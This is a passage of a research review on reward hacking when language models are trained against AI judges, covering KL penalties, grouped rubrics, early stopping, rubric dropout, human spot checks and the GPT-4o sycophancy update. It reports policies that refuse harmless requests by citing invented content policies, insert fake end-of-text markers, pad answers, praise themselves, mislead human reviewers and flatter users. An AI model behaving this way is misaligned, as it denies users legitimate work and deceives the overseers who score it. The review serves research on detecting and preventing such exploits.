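With the standard rubric, the weaker KL penalties removed most of the benefit of training but little of the harm. At β = 0.01, the coverage gain fell from 5.5 points to 1.1, while appropriateness recovered by less than two points. At β = 0.04, the policy recovered most of the lost appropriateness, but its answers also returned to about 4,100 characters and its coverage gain was only 1.8 points.

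The paper concludes that a KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. This fits the standard rubric but is too strong for ProRubric, where the policy trained with β = 0.01 kept 3.9 points of extra coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. The conclusion also depends somewhat on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna rated the standard policy's appropriateness at 14.4 without a penalty and 20.2 at β = 0.01, compared with 33.7 for the untrained model.

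The penalty may have improved ProRubric's trade-off, or it may just have left the policy less trained. In a separate set of runs without a penalty, ProRubric policies still scored 50.3 for appropriateness at step 50, compared with 55.8 for the untrained model on the same questions. A short run might therefore do as well as a penalized one. The published training curves show only appropriateness, not how much coverage the policy had gained by step 50.

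### What changing the reward achieved

The medical exploit required only ordinary changes to an answer's text. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore omit that recommendation and still increase its reward by naming one more item.

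ProRubric changes this incentive by sorting the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group has five criteria of equal weight w, and the policy meets each one independently. In an ordinary sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by a small amount adds w times that amount to the expected reward. In the group, the same improvement is worth

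$$5w \times p^4$$

times that amount, where p is the chance of meeting each of the other four. At p = 0.5 this is 0.31w, and at p = 0.95 it is 4.1w. Isolated easy points lose most of their value, and completing a nearly finished group becomes worth much more.

Without any KL penalty, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Most of the improvement came from grouping the criteria, which raised appropriateness to 34.9 even without rewording them. Appropriateness reached 36.7 when the judge read the whole original checklist and gave one overall rating. Answer length alone did not explain the low appropriateness, since a tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but left the score at 27.1.

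Regrouping had limits too. ProRubric's policy remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, because the reward still adds up credit across groups, so extra material raises it. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, but the reworded ProRubric groups did better.

Liu and colleagues also got a larger effect from changing the judge than from adding a penalty. They trained *reasoning judges*, which write an analysis before giving a score, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its ratings. The gold scores of policies trained against them rose throughout the run.

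Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict which judges the policies exploited. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its score to 89.7, but policies still exploited it. Policies also exploited reasoning judges trained on the gold judge's ratings but not on its reasoning.

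### A gold judge that the policy also fooled

The rising gold scores also came from exploitation. Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

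In its written analysis of that answer, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented policy, called the refusal correct and suggested a score of 9. Its instructions already told it to check for answers crafted to win high scores and rate them very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's much stronger o3. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the section with hard technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard technical prompts. It inserted false end-of-text markers and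 invented extra requirements that its own answer met.

In these runs, the proxy reward and the gold score both rose while the answers became useless, so the usual check for overoptimization would not have detected the problem. The same weakness could affect any result that relies on another language model's scores, including several below.

These runs used no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have blocked the invented policies. A penalty may have been more likely to work here than in the sweep, because the exploit was probably rare at first. Gold scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which suggests that the model almost never produced the full strategy before training.

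### A run that the penalty rescued

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from the KL penalty. They trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The judge rated correctness from 1 to 5, and the policy received extra reward for following a format. For comparison, they also trained policies with a program that checked the final answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems each policy solved.

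| Reward, policy size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy almost stopped solving problems. Unpenalized policies had learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. With the penalty, the larger policy scored 18 points higher than before training. When the program supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the larger policy's score by only half a point, so it did more than slow learning down.

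The penalty helped the smaller policy much less. It raised the score by 3.5 points under the AI judge and lowered it by 7.9 under the program. The researchers ran the smaller policy three times in each setting but report a single result for the larger one, so it is uncertain how much the penalty helped the larger policy. They also did not tune β for this task.

*Gradient regularization*, the method that did best in every row, tries to avoid exploits without holding the policy near the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often depend on narrow quirks of the judge, so that a slight change in the policy's weights loses the high score. They therefore penalize the steepness of the reward. Training maximizes

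$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where J is the expected judge score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference.

The supporting theory assumes that the policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, but language models do not. The method might also lead the policy into a broad, flat region where the judge is wrong, although the researchers saw no such case in their experiments.

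A further experiment helps show whether a KL penalty improves the trade-off or only acts like a shorter run. The researchers fitted reward models to GPT-4.1-nano's preferences, trained policies against them, and stopped each run early based on its win rate against reference answers. Policies with a KL penalty still did better than policies without one. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, the penalty raised the win rate from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. The researchers tried several values of β and kept the best, which favors the penalty somewhat. Still, the result differs from that of Gao and colleagues in 2022, who found that the penalty worked much like early stopping.

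Policy quality also seems to depend on how training proceeds, not only on its theoretical end point. In a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference model to the current policy, so that the penalty measured only drift since the last reset. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. If every stage reached its best policy, i stages would multiply each answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ i times, giving the same final policy as one long run with a coefficient of β/i. In practice, no fixed coefficient they tried performed as well as the resets.

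### Research plans that improved without a penalty

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, checked each plan against ten criteria drawn from a published paper and seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding needless cost.

A 4-billion-parameter policy trained for 200 steps without a KL penalty satisfied 29.7% of the criteria, according to Claude 4 Sonnet. The version with a penalty satisfied 23.3%, and the untrained model satisfied 12.0%. On some guidelines, including the one on specific detail, the penalized policy got worse with further training while the unpenalized one did not. The researchers read plans to look for exploitation and saw no obvious cases.

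This effect is surprisingly large, given that the coefficient they report, for a related comparison of judges, is only 0.001. The same coefficient made no visible difference to exploitation in the sweep by Liu and colleagues, and so small a penalty hardly restricts where training can end up. The gap may come from the path training took or from chance differences between two runs. The stated margin of error of 0.9 points reflects the sample of test goals, not the variation between repeated runs.

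The main model gives stronger evidence because human experts evaluated it. Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy without any penalty, using a frozen copy of its starting version as the judge. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the starting version's on 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31. But they also found the new plans less feasible and thought it somewhat less clear how to carry them out. The judge had not detected the growing cost and complexity.

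This result is a counterexample to the idea that training against an AI judge is useful only with a KL penalty. It does not refute the broader claim that weak optimization makes judge biases tolerable, because the researchers restrained training in other ways. They chose the policy from step 100, before the judge's scores and Claude's diverged. They also capped plans at 750 words, hid the criteria from the policy and told the judge to list weaknesses before scoring.

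### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Judge and policy | β tested | Effect of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | General instructions | 14B judge, 8B policy | 0.001 to 0.1 | No protection |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Medical advice | Doubao-mini judge, 4B policy | 0.005 to 0.04 | Mostly held the policy back |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Grade-school math | 1.5B judge, 0.5B and 1.5B policies | 0.05 | Prevented collapse at 1.5B, small gain at 0.5B |
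| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | 30B judge, 4B policy | 0.001 | Lowered the final score |

Judge size does not explain the pattern, since the penalty helped most with the smallest judge. The penalty's effect more likely depends on whether a good answer can earn as much reward as the exploit. In the math task, a correct solution can get full marks, and the larger policy solved 37.5% of problems before training. If correct solutions started out far more common than answers full of stray brackets, a KL penalty tends to keep them more common. Without the penalty, nothing pulls the policy back once it starts to favor the brackets.

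The medical rubric has no such protection because it scores padded answers higher than focused ones. The reward favors the worse behavior, so a KL penalty can only limit how far the policy moves toward it. The same may be true of the non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' study, if exploits scored near 9 and honest answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy rarely scored that high.

How common the exploit was before training probably also matters, though none of the four studies measured it directly. The best evidence comes from the medical experiments. Before training, on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. That share rose to about 45% after training. Training therefore amplified a failure that was already common, which is the kind that KL penalties handle worst. The math exploit looks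 much rarer, but this is a guess without a count of brackets and tags in the untrained model's answers.

The coefficients are also hard to compare because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Suppose half the answers in a group contain an exploit and the answers are otherwise equally good. The answers with the exploit then score two standard deviations above the rest, whether the original gap was five points or a twentieth of a point. If that gap stayed fixed, the best policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the exploit's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Real groups also vary in quality, which makes the gap smaller, but even the largest coefficient in the sweep by Liu and colleagues may have restrained the policy only weakly. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this rescaling, so their coefficient of 0.05 is on a different scale from the others.

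Training length may account for some of the remaining difference. The medical runs made about 600 weight updates, while the longest runs by Liu and colleagues made about 4,800 at the same learning rate. A policy that has changed little after 300 steps may have reached the limit set by the penalty, or it may still be moving slowly toward the exploit. To tell which, researchers would have to continue the penalized runs and compare them with unpenalized policies at equal KL divergence. If answer quality were the same at equal divergence, a shorter run without the penalty would have worked just as well.

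## Stopping training before the judge is exploited

Early stopping limits optimization strength directly, but the developer has to know when to stop. The judge's score rises during both real improvement and exploitation, so the developer needs another measure to tell them apart.

### The missing stopping signal

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the training procedure saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and scores each one on a development set. It stops when the best score so far improves by less than a small amount ε over H evaluations in a row, then restores the best checkpoint. This works only if the development score falls, or at least levels off, when the answers stop improving.

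Scoring responses to new prompts with the training judge does not provide such a score. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) selected a checkpoint this way, and the held-out score rose along with the training reward throughout the run. This is evidence against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against overoptimization of the judge. The paper acknowledges that it had no measurements from another judge or from human raters.

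Developers could use a theoretical rule to decide when to stop training without a second judge, but following it means giving up some of the reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent walks across, where they knew the true reward. They mixed the true reward with a random one to build imperfect proxies, then optimized each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They also derived a rule that provably stops before the fall if the developer knows a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. For an AI judge, estimating that limit would require trusted scores. The rule's cautious stopping point also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average.

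### A weak and a strong judge compared

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how exploitation grows during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubric rewards, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics for evaluation only. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. All runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

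Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate at } t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. Here $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

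| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These rates cover only new credits, so they do not mean that 65% of the policy's score was false. The high starting rates mostly reflect mistakes the weak judge made from the start. The rates may have risen later because the policy got better at exploiting those mistakes, or because it ran out of real improvements while false credits kept coming at the same pace. Either way, further training brought less and less real benefit. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

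The exploits were ordinary grading mistakes rather than strange strings. In about a third of the 53,447 false credits, the judge credited a whole requirement when the answer met only part of it. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

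The two medical runs diverged in the same way on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded with separate rubrics. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper calls this a loss of a quarter of the gain, although its published scores work out to 19%. Under the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. So training too long against the weak judge lost some, but not all, of the improvement on this benchmark. Each setting had only one run, so it is unclear how much the peak would move if the training were repeated.

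### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running the panel takes many calls to expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they compute how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

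$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% with the rubric and 25% without it, that token contributes log 0.25 − log 0.5, or about −0.69. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

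The measure is useful because, even before training, the policy writes much better answers by the panel's standards when the rubric is in its prompt. The panel scored its medical answers at 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, so the gap compared the policy with a stable target. Learning phrases that only fool the training judge does not necessarily move the policy toward that target.

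In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and the two had a correlation of at least 0.91. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run. For the medical runs with the weak judge, the peaks were as follows:

| Policy size | Gap closest to zero | Panel score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14B | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32B | Step 325 | Step 400 |

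Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, while choosing the one with the highest training score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap worked as a signal, but the loss it avoided was small compared with the roughly 13 points the 7B policy had gained by its peak. A developer also cannot recognize a peak until later checkpoints score lower, so in practice the developer trains past the best checkpoint and then returns to it.

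### Flaws in the rubric itself

In the medical run with the strong judge, every signal so far favored more training. The exploitation rate was flat, and the panel's score and the gap both kept improving until near the end. The researchers then had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

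| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the balance of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. The size of the preference also depends partly on the instructions for the comparison without rubrics, which told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer.

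A stopping rule based on the rubric score would have let this run continue, whichever judge applied the rubric. So would a rule based on the self-internalization gap, since the gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes to satisfy the rubric. HealthBench would not have helped either, because the policy's score there rose by almost half while judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. This probably happened because 76.1% of HealthBench's weight rewards the presence of content. A developer would have needed an evaluation that penalized what the rubric ignored to notice the decline.

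### When exploitation begins

Testing a stopping signal properly requires knowing when exploitation started, which is usually unclear in a real run. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted the bias themselves. In the testbed described earlier, one judge scores each answer normally and a second adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as certain words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed three-part structure. The policy receives only the total score, but the researchers record the two parts separately.

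They define the start of exploitation as the first step at which both the bonus's average contribution to the reward and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature pass a threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result. For self-praise on instruction-following tasks, all 12 combinations placed the start between steps 478 and 492. For the three-part structure, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443, so some exploits have no clear starting point.

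The onset of exploitation seems to depend on how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers divided by the odds of it appearing in unsuccessful ones. Onset came by step 116 for the three biases with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, at step 301 for one with a ratio of 0.86, and after step 450 for the two with ratios below 0.6. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever features accompany them. A few hundred steps without exploitation are therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps after onset, which leaves little time to react.

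Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could find when exploitation began from the training logs. Their detector, an agent running on Qwen3.5-plus, was given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the planted bias. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and then searched the steps in between. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor read three answers and their written reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It found no exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving it the judge's scores did not help.

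These results come from finished runs, so the detector had access to late answers in which the exploit was obvious. A monitor used during training would have to detect the exploit while it was still uncommon. The comparison also covered only runs with exploitation, so it did not measure how often the agent would stop a healthy run by mistake.

### Reducing the cost of stopping late

Developers who cannot time the stop precisely can try to make timing mistakes less harmful. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion is rewarded every time. It scores all answers to the same prompt with the same shortened rubric to keep their scores comparable. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps on separate medical and science benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet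 4.6 for the gold score.

With full rubrics, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy reached its highest gold score around step 240. It then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The science policy's gold score fell by more than 21 points between its peak and step 600. The table gives gold scores in percent.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
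|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout had little effect on the peak and mainly reduced the decline that followed. The difference persisted when the researchers continued the 50% runs for two full passes through the data. Still, stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a policy scoring 67.5, compared with 57.4 for a dropout policy that kept training. Dropout therefore limits the damage from stopping late, but developers still need a good signal for when to stop.

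A possible explanation is the noise that dropout adds. Removing criteria at random leaves the direction of the reward unchanged on average, but makes the reward noisier, especially for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, an advantage of 1 that comes from one criterion has a variance of 0.25, while the same advantage spread evenly over ten criteria has a variance of 0.025. Noise slows learning, so it should slow narrow exploits more than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. Removing too many criteria hurts performance. At 60% removal, the late medical score fell to 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout.

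Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method because any copy that remains can still reward an exploit. Removing each of two such criteria independently with 50% probability eliminates both only a quarter of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and removes them together, so both are eliminated half the time. In the reported comparisons, it improved the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

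Most of these results come from single runs and call for caution, because the one setting that the researchers repeated gave different scores. With the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, two runs with ordinary 50% dropout had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so one run suggests a gain of three points and the other no gain. The seven-point gain in science is much larger than the three-point difference between the repeated runs, but the two-point gain in medicine is smaller.

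### Choosing a checkpoint with a stronger judge

Developers can use a cheap judge for the millions of scores that training requires, and decide when to stop by comparing a few dozen checkpoints using a better judge and held-out benchmarks. In the dropout experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers could afford to run it every 20 steps, and its scores revealed the decline. Tests with checkable answers can also reveal a decline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a policy that exploited a reward model for helpfulness and got worse at complex reasoning tasks.

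This is a good reply to the worry that nobody would notice the exploitation, but it weakens premise 4, which attributes good results to weak optimization alone. Here a short run works because the stopping point was chosen using a second, more accurate evaluation. Reusing the stopping step from an earlier project is a poor substitute for that evaluation, because exploitation can begin much sooner under a different reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the policy exploited its judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it evaluated them one at a time.

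The second evaluation also has to make different mistakes from the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known better choice and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight judge. A frontier model should therefore catch most of a small training judge's mistakes, at least on ordinary answers.

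The situation changes when the training judge is itself a frontier model. No clearly stronger judge may exist, and another company's model offers less independence than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

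$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

Adding two frontier judges to the first thus provides less than half a judge's worth of extra evidence. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, cross-checking will become less informative as developers move to better judges. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

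These correlations describe errors on fixed sets of answers. Training is a harder test because it pushes the model toward whatever the judge overrates, and a second judge may overrate the same things. Liu and colleagues' gold judge, for example, also overrated invented content policies.

The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues has a related weakness. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and science experts' grades, and the strong training judge scored just over 80. By that standard, the panel was no more accurate than the judge it was checking. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs (15% to 28%) may therefore have been correct.

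Even a held-out benchmark unrelated to the training judge can fail to reveal that a policy is exploiting that judge. In the testbed of Wang, Hao and colleagues, a policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who used Arena-Hard to choose between them would have wrongly kept the self-praising policy.

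When no stronger judge is available, developers can sometimes check grades by rerunning the same model with different instructions, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did for self-praising answers. For their final comparisons, they also required a judge to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. But the stricter instructions named the exploit, which was claiming correctness or compliance, so someone had to discover it first.

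## Human spot checks and fresh human feedback

Developers often discover an exploit when someone reads the policy's answers and notices something odd. Reviewers can inspect a sample of answers, managers can veto a release, and experts can grade new answers that developers then use to correct the judge during training.

Only some human checks keep optimization weak, although the weak-optimization claim includes human checks among the things that do. Inspection has no effect until somebody acts on the results, and a veto comes after training has ended. New grades can even allow stronger optimization, because a judge corrected with them stays useful for longer.

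### How many answers to read

Suppose a share q of the policy's answers contain an exploit, and a reviewer reads n answers chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them contains the exploit is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of an exploit that appears in 1% of answers. If the exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including it, and raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 answers.

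The reviewer also has to recognize the exploit. Let d be the probability of recognizing it in an answer that contains it, and q the exploit's rate. If reviewers miss it through separate lapses of attention, the probability of catching it at least once is $1-(1-qd)^n$. If they miss it because the trick convinces them, they will probably miss every copy, so the probability is $d(1-(1-q)^n)$. The table uses d = 0.35.

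| Sample | Exploit appears | Caught, separate lapses | Caught, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers, 1% exploit | 95% | 65% | 33% |
| 1,000 answers, 0.1% exploit | 63% | 30% | 22% |

Reading more answers can make up for lapses, and about 850 is enough to bring the probability in the first row back to 95%. Reading more helps little with a blind spot, because the probability can then never exceed 35%.

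### Wrong answers that convince reviewers

A recognition rate of 0.35 is realistic for some tasks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check the answers of 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests.

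The researchers used three training rewards. Two were reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The third rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
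|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, reviewers recognized 59% of wrong answers before training and only 35% afterwards. Random guessing would have caught half. These rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions don't explain the drop.

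After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Reviewers who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they had not become lazier.

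Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people because of flaws in the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study.

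These rewards imitated human judgment, so a trick that raised the reward was likely to fool people too. An AI judge can make quite different mistakes, such as accepting a lone "{" as the solution to a math problem. Any reader would reject that answer, so d for this exploit is close to 1. The low recognition rates apply to weaknesses that judges and people share, such as trusting a detailed and confident argument.

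More time might help reviewers, but the study did not vary the time limit, and reading 300 programs for even ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Wen and colleagues note that developers can usually spot a bad model from a few examples, but warn that this kind of error may fool them too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even when reviewers notice a problem, the developer may release the model anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

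OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

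User feedback was part of the reward, so this was not a pure AI-judge case. OpenAI did not specify what produced its primary signal. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no pre-release test for it. The company released the model despite the experts' concerns because users had responded well.

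The user trial was a poor tiebreaker because OpenAI evaluates such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on both the reward and the trial.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

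OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. Until then, it had used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned early trials for volunteers in some cases, and promised to give spot checks more weight.

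More samples would not have solved this problem. The experts had already seen enough to be uneasy, but they had not identified what was wrong, and no rule made their unease grounds for stopping the release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

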